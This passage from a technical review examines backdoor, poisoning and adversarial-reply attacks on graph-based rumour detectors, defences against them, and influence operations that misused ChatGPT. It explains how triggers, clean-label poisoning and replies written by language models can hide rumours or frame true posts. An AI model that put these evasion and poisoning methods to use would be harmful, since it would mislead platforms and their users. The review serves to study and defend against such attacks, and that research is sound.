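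The 99.89% success rate on Twitter15 is therefore evidence that a backdoor can frame posts. A backdoor could probably also hide rumours there, since Twitter16 has the same four labels in similar proportions, but the published figure doesn't measure this.

The Twitter16 figures also include true and unverified rumours, and only about a third of the trees outside the target class are false rumours. This makes no difference for the GCN and BiGCN, which mislabelled every tree with a trigger. But GAT's 68.34% is an average across all three types, so the rate for false rumours alone could be very different.

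### Backdoors without control over labels

IBAttack's most demanding assumption, that the attacker controls labels, is common in work on other kinds of graphs. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025) notes that current graph backdoors often require access to both the training data and its labels, and lists attacks that need less access as a direction for future research.

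A clean-label backdoor avoids the problem by putting the trigger only into examples that already have the target label. To hide rumours, an attacker would add trigger replies to genuine non-rumours and let the fact-checkers label them correctly. *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (2025) describes such an attack on whole-graph classification. The attack uses naturally occurring nodes in the training data as triggers, so it doesn't alter the graphs' structure. The paper also notes that there has been very little research on clean-label backdoors for this task.

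Clean-label backdoor attacks usually succeed less often than those that change the training labels. *A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task* (2024) explains that the model tends to learn the ordinary features of the target class, which already predict the label, and relies less on the trigger.

To see why, suppose the toy detector also learns a discount, which it subtracts from a post's score if a tenth of the replies contain a certain phrase. The phrase never occurs in clean data, so the discount starts at zero. The threshold stays at 0.6.

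- An attacker with control over labels adds the phrase to rumours that score 0.8 and relabels them as non-rumours. To fit these labels, the detector has to learn a discount of at least 0.2. A later rumour that scores 0.75 then passes if its replies contain the phrase.
- A clean-label attacker adds the phrase to non-rumours that score 0.4. The detector already labels them correctly, so the discount can stay at zero and the backdoor never forms.
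- If the clean-label attacker instead chooses non-rumours that score 0.7, which the detector wrongly flags, it needs a discount of at least 0.1 to fit their correct labels. Rumours that score up to 0.7 can then pass with the phrase.

Researchers who study image classifiers have also poisoned difficult examples instead of random ones. Against a rumour detector, an attacker would add replies to true stories that look like rumours. This is closer than IBAttack to what an account holder can do, so it would better test the risk to a working platform.

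An attacker may instead control labels but not content. *A Clean-graph Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks with Poisoned Label Only* (2024) uses as its trigger combinations of features that some nodes already have, and changes only those nodes' labels. A dishonest annotator could do this to a rumour collection without adding any replies. Like the clean-label attacks, this attack has not been tested on rumour detectors.

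### Defences that nobody has tried on propagation trees

Jin and colleagues did not test IBAttack against any backdoor defence, and it appears that no one has since. Many defences exist for other graphs, but most recent ones, including *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (2024) and *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026), protect models that classify individual nodes in one large graph.

*Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026) presents CoGBD, a defence that reduced GTA's success rate to between 0% and 0.89% on three graphs, while accuracy stayed within half a point of a model trained on clean data. On two of the graphs, CoGBD found only a third of the trigger nodes but nearly all the nodes that the triggers were attached to, which was enough to stop the attack. It would need adapting for collections of propagation trees, where each label belongs to a whole tree and a defender would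 have to identify poisoned trees instead of poisoned nodes.

Two simpler defences would be easier to transfer. One removes edges between dissimilar nodes. It would probably miss many of IBAttack's trigger replies because of the similarity penalty, and in a tree it would also cut off genuine replies that change the subject.

The other defence removes nodes whose vectors look unusual compared with the rest of the data. *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* (2024) presents an attack that keeps its triggers within the normal range to get past this check. IBAttack has no such safeguard, since it only requires each reply to resemble its parent. If its vectors contain values that real text can't produce, a simple check might remove most of them, though it would be less useful against triggers that someone had written.

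Some defences already apply to the classification of whole graphs, so they could be used on propagation trees more directly:

- *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* tests randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of a graph and takes the most common verdict. It worked in some cases and failed in others.
- *Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability* (2022) uses explanations of the model's verdicts to find poisoned graphs. The defender needs a small set of trusted examples to decide what counts as suspicious.
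- *MADE* (2024) assumes a defender who controls only the training process, and tries to train a clean model on the poisoned data.
- *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* (2024) combines seven measures derived from such explanations. Its best F1 scores, which combine the share of poisoned graphs found with the share of alarms that are correct, were 0.911 for random triggers, 0.884 for clean-label ones and 0.859 for triggers adapted to each graph.

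IBAttack's triggers adapt to each tree, so the last of these scores is the most relevant. A detector that found 86% of poisoned graphs would miss three or four of the 25 poisoned trees in Twitter16. That is slightly fewer than the number poisoned at a 1% rate, the lowest that Jin and colleagues tried. IBAttack may also be harder to detect with the explanation methods than a subgraph trigger, because its replies are scattered across the tree and don't form a connected pattern.

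### Lurker uses a backdoor to detect rumours

Another 2025 paper, *Lurker* by Lin, Xue and colleagues, has "backdoor attack" in its subtitle but uses a backdoor to detect rumours, not to attack a detector. They propose that popular rumours have a special propagation structure, especially early in their spread, which may come from bots and other forms of manipulation. They use causal analysis to find the part of the graph that determines whether a post counts as a rumour, then plant this structure in their own detection model as a trigger so that the model responds to it. The structure also identifies the accounts important to the rumour's spread, which makes the verdict easier to explain.

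Lin and colleagues report improvements of up to 33.1% in attack success rate and 61.8% in clean accuracy drop over two other methods. Because the defender chose the trigger here, a higher success rate should mean that the model recognises the planted structure more reliably, whereas in an attack paper it would mean that the detector makes more of the mistakes the attacker wants. The two figures therefore can't be compared with IBAttack's.

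The approach may create a weakness, because a model that responds strongly to one structure could be easy to mislead. An attacker could use accounts they control to reproduce that structure around a true post, or add enough other activity to hide it around a rumour.

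## Detectors trained to resist the attacks

Most defences for graph-based rumour detectors change how the detector learns. For example, Yang and colleagues trained CGAT on simulated camouflage, and Zeng and colleagues retrained five detectors on the shares that SI2AF added. Others prepare the detector for hostile replies, noise, or attacks on the most influential messages.

Judging a defence takes at least three figures: the detector's accuracy on clean posts, its accuracy under attack, and the accuracy of an undefended detector under the same attack. Without the third, a small loss of accuracy under attack could just mean that the attack was weak.

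### Training on hostile replies

Ordinary training threads probably contain no replies written to mislead a detector. In *Adversary-Aware Rumor Detection*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a second model to write such replies and used them to train the detector.

AARD consists of a detector and a generator. The detector uses BERT to read the whole thread at once, so each message's vector can reflect all the others. It then weights each edge using the vectors of the two messages that edge connects, passes information along the weighted edges with a GCN, and classifies the average of the resulting vectors.

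The generator writes one reply and chooses which message it answers. In one example, the detector's estimated probability that a post was a rumour ranged from 30% to 70% depending on where the hostile reply went. Picking a single position gives no gradient to learn from, so during training the generator spreads the reply over all positions, with a probability for each. It adjusts these probabilities using the detector's gradients, which requires white-box access.

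Training has three stages:

1. The generator learns to write the next genuine reply in a thread, while the detector learns to classify threads.
2. The detector stays fixed while the generator learns to reverse its verdicts. A penalty for text unlike real replies discourages nonsense.
3. The generator stays fixed while the detector learns from the attacked threads, with their correct labels.

The table shows the detector's accuracy before and after the third stage.

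| Dataset | Before: clean | Before: attacked | After: clean | After: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 93.5% | 71.1% | 93.1% | 92.4% |
| Twitter16 | 90.2% | 59.8% | 89.7% | 87.9% |
| PHEME | 84.8% | 74.9% | 83.9% | 82.5% |

A single reply per thread caused this damage. The test groups true, false and unverified rumours together, so about three-quarters of the posts in the two Twitter collections count as rumours. Under attack, the original detector therefore did worse than a model that labels every post a rumour. The edge weights gave some protection on those collections, where accuracy fell to 62.2% and 51.5% without them, but made almost no difference on PHEME.

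The third stage seems to repair nearly all the damage, but only against a generator that is no longer being trained. Song and colleagues do not describe retraining the generator to attack the improved detector.

The generated replies may also reveal a thread's label. The generator answered a post about a police shooting, which the dataset labels a rumour, by writing that it was "not a false alarm". It answered a true report of a broadcaster's death with disbelief. A detector trained on such threads could learn to associate reassurance with rumours and disbelief with non-rumours. This could explain why the retrained detector, without edge weights, was more accurate on attacked Twitter16 threads (86.7%) than on clean ones (83.9%).

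Tong and colleagues' CogniDir also trains on generated attacks, but its detector encodes an article and its comments with BERT and ignores who replied to whom. Because the detector doesn't use a graph, CogniDir's results are only indirect evidence about graph-based detectors such as BiGCN.

Three language models write the hostile comments, which distort facts, confuse the argument or manipulate emotions. After each pass through the training data, CogniDir gives each kind of comment a vulnerability score s, which is high if the detector handles that kind badly. In the next pass, each kind's share of the hostile comments is proportional to s + 1. Scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, for example, would give shares of 27%, 31% and 42%.

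The F1 score, which balances missed fakes against false alarms, rose sharply on attacked stories:

| Dataset | Test stories | Original comments | Attacked, before training | Attacked, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo16 | 182 | 95.5% | 79.2% | 94.5% |
| Weibo20 | 296 | 93.6% | 72.8% | 94.7% |
| RumourEval-19 | 55 | 82.2% | 55.2% | 81.2% |

Tong and colleagues also report that the mean attack success rate fell to 11.6% after training. Before training, the rate was 14.5% with no hostile comments and 28.7% with three. It must therefore include mistakes that the detector would have made without an attack, so it does not measure the share of verdicts that the attacks changed.

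The same three language models generated the training and test comments. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not exhaustively test attacks from other models or with other prompts, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise comments from those three models.

### Representations that tolerate noise

Some detectors are designed to resist disturbances in general. They use contrastive learning, which trains a model to give similar vectors to examples that belong together, such as two altered copies of one tree, and different vectors to examples that don't. If the training works, a few odd replies should barely change a tree's vector.

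GACL (2022) combines contrastive learning with adversarial examples, but it was the most vulnerable of the three detectors that *SINCon* tested against HMIA-LLM, which uses replies written by a language model. Its accuracy on Weibo fell to 49.3%, below the 50.4% it would score by labelling every post a non-rumour. Replies prepared against a different detector, GARD, cut GACL's accuracy to 50.0%.

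One possible reason is that random noise partly cancels out, while an attack doesn't. If 50 replies each shift some feature by 0.3 in a random direction, their average shift is typically about 0.04. If they all shift it in the same direction, the average is 0.3, so a detector that tolerates random noise can still fail under attack.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried to cover both cases with a newer system, ADAAT, described in *Rumor Detection with Adaptive Data Augmentation and Adversarial Training*. ADAAT estimates how important each edge and feature is, and is more likely to alter the less important ones. It also uses adversarial training to create vectors that are hard to classify, and includes these in the contrastive learning. On clean data, its accuracy was on average 3.6 percentage points higher than that of earlier methods on Twitter15, 4.5 on Twitter16 and 2.5 on PHEME. On attacked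 test data, its accuracy fell by only 1.3, 1.4 and 1.2 points, respectively.

These losses are far smaller than GACL's, but the figures come from different tests, so they don't show that ADAAT would withstand HMIA-LLM. ADAAT mostly alters the parts of a tree that matter least, while HMIA-LLM attaches its replies to the most influential message, so any protection against that attack would probably have to come from the adversarial vectors.

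### Evening out the influence of messages

HMIA-LLM works on the assumption that some messages affect the verdict more than others. *SINCon* proposes to remove this advantage by training the detector to give all messages a similar, small influence.

For each training tree, SINCon ranks the messages by the same influence score that HMIA-LLM uses to choose positions. It masks the top 10% of messages in one copy of the tree and the bottom 10% in another. If the detector treats both copies like the original, neither group can have much influence on its own.

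The loss for tree i is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \frac{e(s_i^{\text{top}}, s_i^{\text{bot}}) + e(s_i, s_i^{\text{bot}}) + e(s_i, s_i^{\text{top}})}{\sum_{j} e(s_i, s_j) + \sum_{j \neq i}\big[e(s_i, s_j^{\text{bot}}) + e(s_i, s_j^{\text{top}})\big]}$$

Here s_i is the vector of the complete tree, and s_i^top and s_i^bot are the vectors of the copies without its top and bottom messages. e(a, b) is exp(sim(a, b)/τ), where sim is cosine similarity and τ is a setting that controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences. The numerator grows as the three versions of the tree become more alike. The denominator compares the tree with the others in the same training batch, which stops the detector from giving every tree the same vector.

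Suppose τ is 1 and a batch has two trees with a similarity of 0 between them. If all three versions of the first tree have the same vector, the loss is −log(8.15/5.72), or about −0.35. If the version with the top messages masked instead has a similarity of 0 to the other two, the numerator falls to 4.72 and the loss rises to 0.19. Training then pushes the detector to rely less on those messages.

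The full training objective adds this to the usual classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}}(G) + \alpha_1\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}}(G^{\text{top}}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}}(G^{\text{bot}})\big] + \alpha_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{SINCon}}$$

L_sup measures classification errors on the original trees and the masked copies, and α₁ and α₂ set the weights of the extra terms.

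The table shows accuracy without and with SINCon when HMIA-LLM attacks each detector directly.

| Detector | Twitter: clean | Twitter: attacked | Weibo: clean | Weibo: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiGCN | 89.8% → 90.2% | 76.0% → 88.3% | 91.4% → 90.9% | 64.6% → 87.0% |
| GACL | 87.5% → 85.8% | 53.5% → 82.5% | 92.0% → 90.4% | 49.3% → 85.4% |
| GARD | 89.2% → 87.9% | 68.5% → 77.1% | 93.1% → 91.7% | 71.9% → 82.3% |

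If these accuracies cover all test posts, SINCon reduced the share of Weibo rumours that the attack hid from about 54% to 8% for BiGCN, from 86% to 10% for GACL, and from 43% to 19% for GARD. GARD was the best detector on clean Weibo posts but gained least from the defence. When the tests in which the attacker prepared replies on a different detector are included, SINCon raised accuracy under attack by 16.6 points on average and lowered accuracy on clean posts by about 1.4 points.

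All the hostile replies came from one language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Newer models might follow the attack's instructions better or write replies that the defence handles less well.

#### Does the protection come from balanced influence?

The gains are large, but further tests in *SINCon* cast doubt on the explanation for them. One test varies the share of messages masked when training BiGCN. With a share of 0, both copies are identical to the original, so there is no difference in influence to even out. Yet accuracy under attack on Twitter was still 87.3%, compared with 88.3% at a share of 10% and 76.0% for the undefended detector. Nearly all the improvement on Twitter therefore appeared without masking.

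On Weibo, masking seemed to help more, as accuracy under attack rose from 76.0% with no masking to 87.0% with a masking share of 10%. However, the 76.0% figure exactly matches the published result for undefended Twitter, so it may be a copying error.

Another test masks random messages instead of the most and least influential. Accuracy under attack was lower than with the standard version, at 81.8% on Twitter and 80.2% on Weibo, and *SINCon* treats this as evidence for choosing messages by influence. But accuracy on clean posts was also lower, at 82.0% and 84.3%. The attack lowered the randomly masked version's accuracy by 0.3 points on Twitter and 4.1 on Weibo, compared with 1.9 and 3.9 for the standard version. Random masking thus made the detector less accurate but about equally resistant to the attack.

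The test without the contrastive loss also gave a puzzling result. On Weibo, α₁ and α₂ are both only 0.0001, so removing the contrastive term should leave something close to ordinary training, but accuracy on clean posts with BiGCN was 82.7%, compared with 91.4% for ordinary training. Something else probably differed between the runs, so it is hard to tell which part of SINCon provides the protection.

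### Measuring what an attack costs

Another way to test a defence is to count the accounts, edges or comments needed to change a verdict, as MiBTack does for general graphs. Accuracy under a fixed budget doesn't measure how much larger an attack would have to be to get past the defence.

A greedy search gives a simple estimate of how many edges or comments an attacker must add to change a detector's verdict. It adds whichever edge or comment helps the attack most, then repeats until the verdict changes. The result is only an upper limit on the number needed, since a better search might find an attack with fewer additions. A weak search can therefore make a detector look more robust than it is.

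Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Rumor Detection with A Novel Graph Neural Network Approach*, propose a detector that combines a user-post graph with a propagation tree. They argue that malicious users often coordinate across several posts, which a single tree cannot show. According to the abstract, they use a greedy analysis of three attacks, on the graph, on the comments and on both at once, and find that disguising the links between users takes a lot of effort and that the detector is more robust than the best existing method.

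The paper contains no results to support these conclusions. It doesn't describe how the search works, how cost is defined, or how many edges or comments any attack needed. Although an attack analysis is announced, the evaluation compares only accuracy on clean data, where the detector scored 86.0% on Twitter15 and 85.3% on Twitter16, against 82.7% and 82.1% for BiGCN. The model is called "MODEL" in some places and "REPORT" in others, so the paper may be an unfinished draft. It is still plausible that a detector using two graphs would be harder to mislead than a detector using one.

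Shao, Yao and colleagues (2020) published an earlier cost analysis of this kind in *Misinformation Detection and Adversarial Attack Cost Analysis in Directional Social Networks*. They studied FADE, which groups accounts by their features and how they spread information, then looks for suspicious groups. They found that evading FADE had a high attack cost if the campaign had to remain equally effective. This condition matters because any campaign can avoid detection by doing less. FADE has a similar motivation to Liu's detector, but it looks for groups of fake accounts rather than classifying posts as rumours.

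### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. Testing a defence only against older attacks can make it seem much stronger than it is, as a change to the toy detector illustrates.

The toy detector's rumour has a suspicion of 0.8 and three sharers at 0.9. Adding five accounts at 0.1 lowers its score to 0.6, just low enough to pass. If the defender ignores any sharer whose suspicion differs from the post's by more than 0.5, those five accounts no longer count, and neither would 500 like them. The defence would therefore look perfect in a test that used only the old attack. But an attacker who knows the rule can use accounts at 0.3 instead, and fifteen of them bring the score back to 0.6. The defence usefully triples the number of accounts the attacker needs, but it doesn't stop the attack.

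In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) surveyed 49 published defences for GNNs and found that almost none had been tested against an adaptive attack. They chose seven popular defences before running any experiments, and designed attacks against each with full knowledge of the model, its data and its defences. Under these attacks, most were little or no better than an undefended GCN, and some were worse.

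One of the seven, SVD-GCN, replaces the graph with a simplified version that keeps only its broad patterns. This filters out most of the edges that ordinary attacks add. Mujkanovic and colleagues estimated how well each possible edge would survive the filter and favoured the ones most likely to survive. In one setting, SVD-GCN's accuracy on the citation network Cora-ML fell to 9%.

Defences for rumour detectors have had much weaker tests. AARD was tested against the generator it had trained on, and CogniDir against comments from the same sources as its training data. HMIA-LLM adjusts to SINCon only in the number of replies it adds, because it continues until the verdict changes or it reaches its limit. It still chooses text and positions exactly as it would without SINCon. An adaptive test would also try other positions, since SINCon trains the detector to depend less on the messages that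 HMIA-LLM tends to target.

AdRumor-RL's attack on CGAT was closer to an adaptive one because it learned from the hardened detector's own scores, and CGAT's training did not consistently protect it. GACL failed even when the attack was not adapted to it.

The results of Mujkanovic and colleagues apply more directly to some of these defences than to others. AARD's edge weights resemble those in GNNGuard, one of the seven defences they tested, which reduces the influence of edges between dissimilar nodes. SINCon partly resembles GRAND, also one of the seven, which randomly alters its training data and penalises inconsistent predictions. However, they did not test adversarial training, the main method in AARD and CogniDir. Their attacks could also add or remove any edge, while someone with a few accounts can only add replies and shares. Mujkanovic and colleagues note that weaker attacks still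 matter for security, because a real attacker is unlikely to know everything about the model.

*Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) provides more relevant evidence on adversarial training. It tests attacks that add nodes to the Politifact and Gossipcop trees from UPFD. One target is Graphormer, a graph transformer that lets every node exchange information with every other node, not just its neighbours. The paper's training method updates the attack and the model together, so the model learns from a changing attack rather than a fixed one.

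On Politifact, a GCN gained little from this adversarial training. Graphormer, among the least robust models without it, improved greatly and became far more robust than the trained GCN. The success of adversarial training may therefore depend on the detector's architecture, and a model that is easy to mislead beforehand can still be a good choice to train. AARD might have a similar advantage because it uses BERT to compare all the messages in a thread, but testing this would require a generator that keeps learning as the detector improves.

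## How far the test results carry over to working platforms

Researchers tested all these attacks and defences on stored data, not on a working platform. How far the results apply to platforms depends on what the figures measure, whether platforms use such detectors, and whether anyone tries to mislead them.

### What a success rate counts

Zhu et al. and Wang et al. include in their success rates every target the detector misclassified after the attack, including any it had already misclassified before.

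GAFSI's result against UPFD with GAT shows how much this can matter. The published success rate on Politifact's fake stories is 48%, but the detector misclassified 27% of them before the attack. Out of 100 stories, 27 were already wrong and 73 were right. If none of the 27 became right, the attack changed 21 verdicts out of a possible 73:

$$\frac{a - b}{1 - b} = \frac{0.48 - 0.27}{1 - 0.27} \approx 0.29$$

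Here a is the error rate after the attack and b is the error rate before it. The attack misled the detector on about 29% of the stories it had classified correctly before, not 48%. This is an estimate, because an attack can also correct a wrong verdict by accident. An exact figure would require the verdict on each story before and after the attack.

The same correction barely changes the results for detectors that were already accurate. On Gossipcop, UPFD with GAT misclassified only 2% of fake stories before the attack, so the correction lowers GAFSI's figure only from 75% to 74%.

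Zhu and colleagues also tested random shares. Against UPFD with GAT, these had a success rate of 26% on Politifact's fake stories, slightly below the detector's error rate with no attack. Against the GCN on the user-post graph, the success rate was 16%, although the detector had misclassified 20% of the stories before the attack. In both cases the attack seems to have made the detector slightly more accurate.

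### Why the rates can't be ranked

Even corrected rates would not put the attacks in order of strength, because the tests differ in almost everything else:

| Attack | What the main figure measures | Posts attacked | Most the attacker may add |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdRumor-RL | Fall in a weighted ranking score | The attacker's own rumours, from the training set | 60 or 80 edges in total |
| Multi-agent attack | Share of targets misclassified | 62 or 1,547 chosen stories | 350 or 3,000 shares in total |
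| GAFSI | Share of targets misclassified | Every test story, one at a time | As many accounts as the story had sharers |
| HMIA-LLM, as run in *SINCon* | Accuracy after the attack | Every rumour in the test set | 50 replies per rumour |
| IBAttack | Share of triggered posts given the chosen label | Test posts outside the target class | Replies equal to 20% of the tree, plus 5% of training trees |

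The budgets differ especially widely. The multi-agent attack has 350 shares for 62 Politifact stories, or between five and six per story. GAFSI has about 130 accounts per story on the same dataset. A higher success rate for GAFSI could be due to its larger budget alone.

Rates for a single attack also vary between papers. For the multi-agent attack against a GCN on Politifact's fake stories, Wang's team reports 92%, Zeng's 21% and Zhu's 97%. Zhu's version connects the accounts directly to the target and uses GAFSI's budget, while Wang's main tests use indirect action. On Gossipcop, Wang's and Zhu's figures are close for all three GNNs (64% and 63% for the GCN, for example), but this may be a coincidence because the set-ups were so different.

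Comparisons within one paper are safer, provided the attacks had the same targets, budget and detector. They can show that one way of choosing accounts works better than another, but not how often the better one would work elsewhere.

### Rumours are much rarer on a platform

Rumours make up about half of most test collections, or at least a large minority. Casanova and Alvarez labelled just under 100,000 of their nearly 15 million Truth Social posts as election rumours, or about 0.7%. They used a strict definition and looked for only one kind of rumour, so the true share was probably higher, but it would still be far from half.

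Correctly classifying 90% of rumours and 90% of non-rumours would be a good result on the standard datasets. But if 67 of 10,000 posts were rumours, a detector with that accuracy would flag about 60 rumours and 993 other posts, so only about one flag in 18 would be correct. A platform that automatically removed flagged posts would remove many that weren't rumours, so it would have to set a higher threshold or send the flags to reviewers.

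A higher threshold changes how hard the attacks are. In the toy detector, hiding the rumour that scores 0.85 takes five accounts scoring 0.1 when the threshold is 0.6, but only one when it is 0.8.

Framing becomes harder, because an attacker who needed two accounts at 0.9 to frame the accurate report at 0.8 with three sharers at 0.2 now needs 19. Tests on balanced data may therefore make rumours look harder to hide, and true posts easier to frame, than they would be on a platform. The effect on real detectors is unknown, since the attack papers don't report results at the thresholds a platform would need.

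### What a frozen graph leaves out

The graphs in these old datasets are already complete when the attack begins. The attacker adds some shares or replies, the detector classifies the post, and the test ends. On a platform, the post keeps spreading and the detector may classify it again.

This could easily undo an attack. In the earlier example, six good accounts lowered a rumour's score from 0.85 to 0.58. If one more ordinary user with a suspicion of 0.9 then shares the rumour, its score rises to 0.61 and the detector flags it. The detector also flags it if the platform instead suspends two of the six accounts and stops counting their shares, which raises the score to 0.62.

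Other reactions could help the attacker. Fifty new replies might lead the platform to show the post to more people, some of whom would have good records. Or users might notice that the replies are irrelevant and report the post. Tests on a stored graph can't show which of these would happen.

A platform could realistically suspend an attacker's accounts. NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT* reports that the X and Instagram accounts of "Ervin B. Hoskins", a fake American journalist in an Iranian campaign, both appeared to be suspended by the time OpenAI exposed the campaign. Instagram's transparency page listed his account as based in Iran, and X's showed that his account there connected through a West Asian version of the Android app. None of the graphs in the attack papers contains this kind of information.

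Wang and colleagues considered propagation trees an unrealistic target. They argued that an attacker would need too many accounts and that simple outlier checks would catch them. Later attacks did mislead tree-based detectors, but GAFSI's large budget is consistent with the concern about the number of accounts, and GAFSI was not tested against outlier checks. Zhu and colleagues leave to future work the study of how accounts normally engage with posts and the development of a less noticeable attack.

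Adding a fake-account detector to the tests would help, but the data used to train such detectors has its own problems. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan describe research that treats deleted accounts as fake and surviving ones as real, although people close genuine accounts and sophisticated fakes can last for years. The labelled accounts in these datasets are also often far apart in the network, which leaves little graph structure to learn from. An attack that got past a detector trained on such data might still fail on a platform with access to all of its users' activity.

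### Do platforms use these detectors?

In 2019 Twitter announced that it had bought Fabula AI, a London start-up that applied deep learning to graphs to detect "network manipulation". Fabula had been trying to identify disinformation from differences in how false and genuine news spread, according to TechCrunch's *Twitter Bags Deep Learning Talent Behind London Startup, Fabula AI*. BiGCN and UPFD use the same idea.

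However, Twitter's announcement is vague about what the team would build. The first goal it lists is to improve "the health of the conversation", followed by work on spam and abuse, and it also mentions the timeline and recommendations. It doesn't mention a rumour detector, so the purchase is evidence that Twitter was interested in the technology, but not that it used it to detect rumours.

The evidence from Facebook is better. Noorshams, Verma and Hofleitner (2020), in *TIES*, describe a model that judges posts and accounts by their interactions. For a post, it works as follows:

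1. A separate system represents accounts and other items on Facebook as vectors, based on slow-changing links such as friendships and group memberships. It can handle billions of nodes and trillions of edges.
2. TIES takes up to 512 interactions with the post, such as likes, angry reactions, comments and shares. It describes each by the type of action, the vectors of the post and the user, and other details such as the time since the previous interaction.
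3. A neural network reads these descriptions, in most versions as an ordered sequence, and estimates how likely the post is to be misinformation.

Noorshams and colleagues tested TIES on a sample drawn from 130,000 posts, about 10% of which were labelled as misinformation. They compared it with a content model, which used only the posts' text and images. They scored each model by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is close to 1 if the model finds most of the misinformation with few false alarms. Compared with the content model, the best version of TIES scored 0.099 lower and a combination of the two scored 0.047 higher. The team published only these differences, so outsiders can't tell how accurate any of the models was.

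In an August 2020 blog post, *Leveraging online social interactions for enhancing integrity at Facebook*, the same team wrote that TIES features "have been deployed into production". The applications they had tested included misinformation, fake accounts and risky advertisers, but the post doesn't give deployment details for each. Still, the post is direct evidence that a large platform has used interactions and a social graph in its working detectors.

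Like the detectors that researchers attack, TIES considers who interacts with a post. Noorshams and colleagues reason that a post looks more questionable if accounts with a history of spreading misinformation share it or react positively to it. An attacker could try to exploit this by using accounts with good records. But TIES is not a GNN that processes a propagation tree or a user-post graph. Its account vectors draw on friendships, which need the other person's consent, and it can take timing into account, so a sudden burst of shares might itself look suspicious.

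The content model would also limit what an attacker could gain by changing only the interactions. The posts most at risk would be those that the content model misses but the combined system catches. Noorshams and colleagues show a couple of examples. None of the attacks in the previous sections was tested on such a combined system.

Another paper from 2020, *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks*, surveys the field from Facebook's perspective. It mentions comments that express disbelief as a useful signal. An attacker could in principle weaken this signal by adding many other comments. The paper also explains why platforms keep some methods confidential.

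All of this evidence is at least six years old, and moderation has changed since. X relies heavily on Community Notes, which are corrections written by volunteers. A note appears publicly only if contributors who usually disagree rate it helpful. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace its US fact-checking programme with a similar system. Adding replies to a post wouldn't directly change whether a note appears. An attacker who wanted to suppress a note would instead need accounts that can rate notes.

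Large language models are another alternative to graphs. Casanova and Alvarez used one on Truth Social posts, but they are outside researchers, so their choice doesn't show what the platform itself does.

There appears to be no public evidence that any large platform currently labels rumours with a GNN like those in the attack papers. Platforms also do not normally publish their detection thresholds, how often they retrain their detectors, or how much a graph-based score counts towards a decision. Without this information, nobody outside a platform can use an attack's success rate against BiGCN to estimate how many rumours would evade detection there.

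### How coordinated accounts behave

Companies that investigate influence campaigns have published many descriptions of coordinated accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers two campaigns whose operators used ChatGPT.

The Russian operators ran a fake think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center. Its local employees interviewed experts and wrote reports, apparently without knowing who they worked for, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen real outlets. It also generated comments in English and Persian, but these received little attention, according to Fakti.bg's *Iranian and Russian networks used ChatGPT for propaganda*.

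OpenAI found that efforts to place false stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those focused on fake social media accounts, according to KIOS's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). In one case, the operators said they had posed as a Peruvian education authority and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet reported that one event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

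A graph-based detector could miss a story like this even if nobody attacks its graph. Genuine outlets publish it and ordinary readers share it, so it already has the credible sharers that Wang's attacker has to pay for.

Other campaigns did add the kinds of edges and nodes that the attack papers simulate. "Sneer Review", a Chinese operation that OpenAI exposed in June 2025, generated both posts and the replies to them (24 Канал, *OpenAI викрила таємні пропагандистські кампанії Китаю та Росії, в яких використовували ChatGPT*). Security Affairs' *OpenAI bans ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian, Chinese cyber ops* covers an operation that used fake engagement on TikTok, X, Reddit and Facebook. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes accounts that asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. Some attackers evidently can coordinate many shares and replies.

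Their aim, as far as the reports show, was to influence people. Sneer Review's replies imitated a real discussion, and the fake engagement was meant to make posts look popular. Someone trying to mislead a detector would choose replies for how they change its verdict, and might not care whether anyone read them. HMIA-LLM's replies, for example, are designed to differ from the post they answer, which would make them poor propaganda.

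None of these reports documents comments written to mislead a rumour detector. The nearest case is in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), which describes a Chinese operation that ran thousands of fake accounts and filed abusive reports against dissidents' accounts. This attempt to manipulate moderation resembles framing a true post as a rumour, but it used the platform's complaints system rather than adding edges to a graph.

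The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that nobody attacks detectors on working platforms. OpenAI can see what operators ask its models to do but not how a platform's detector responds, while the platform can see the detector's verdicts but can't tell a successful evasion from any other post that passed. Proof of intent would probably have to come from the operators themselves. Several groups have used ChatGPT to write internal reports on their work, so such proof could exist, but the Russian operators also used their reports to claim credit for events they had nothing to do with.

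Comments aimed at human readers can also affect a detector. They may help a rumour evade detection if they come from accounts with good records or crowd out sceptical replies, but they may make it easier to detect if the detector has learned to associate the accounts posting them with rumours. A platform should therefore be able to learn something about how past campaigns affected its detector by comparing the detector's scores with and without the accounts it later removed.

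Another, simpler reason operators may not bother with detectors is that many of their posts reach hardly anyone. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes one case in which most of the posts found had little or no visible engagement. Most posts promoting the "International Burke Institute", a Russian campaign exposed in August 2026, also had few views, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. For these operators, finding an audience was probably a bigger problem than getting past a rumour detector.

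### What an offline test can establish

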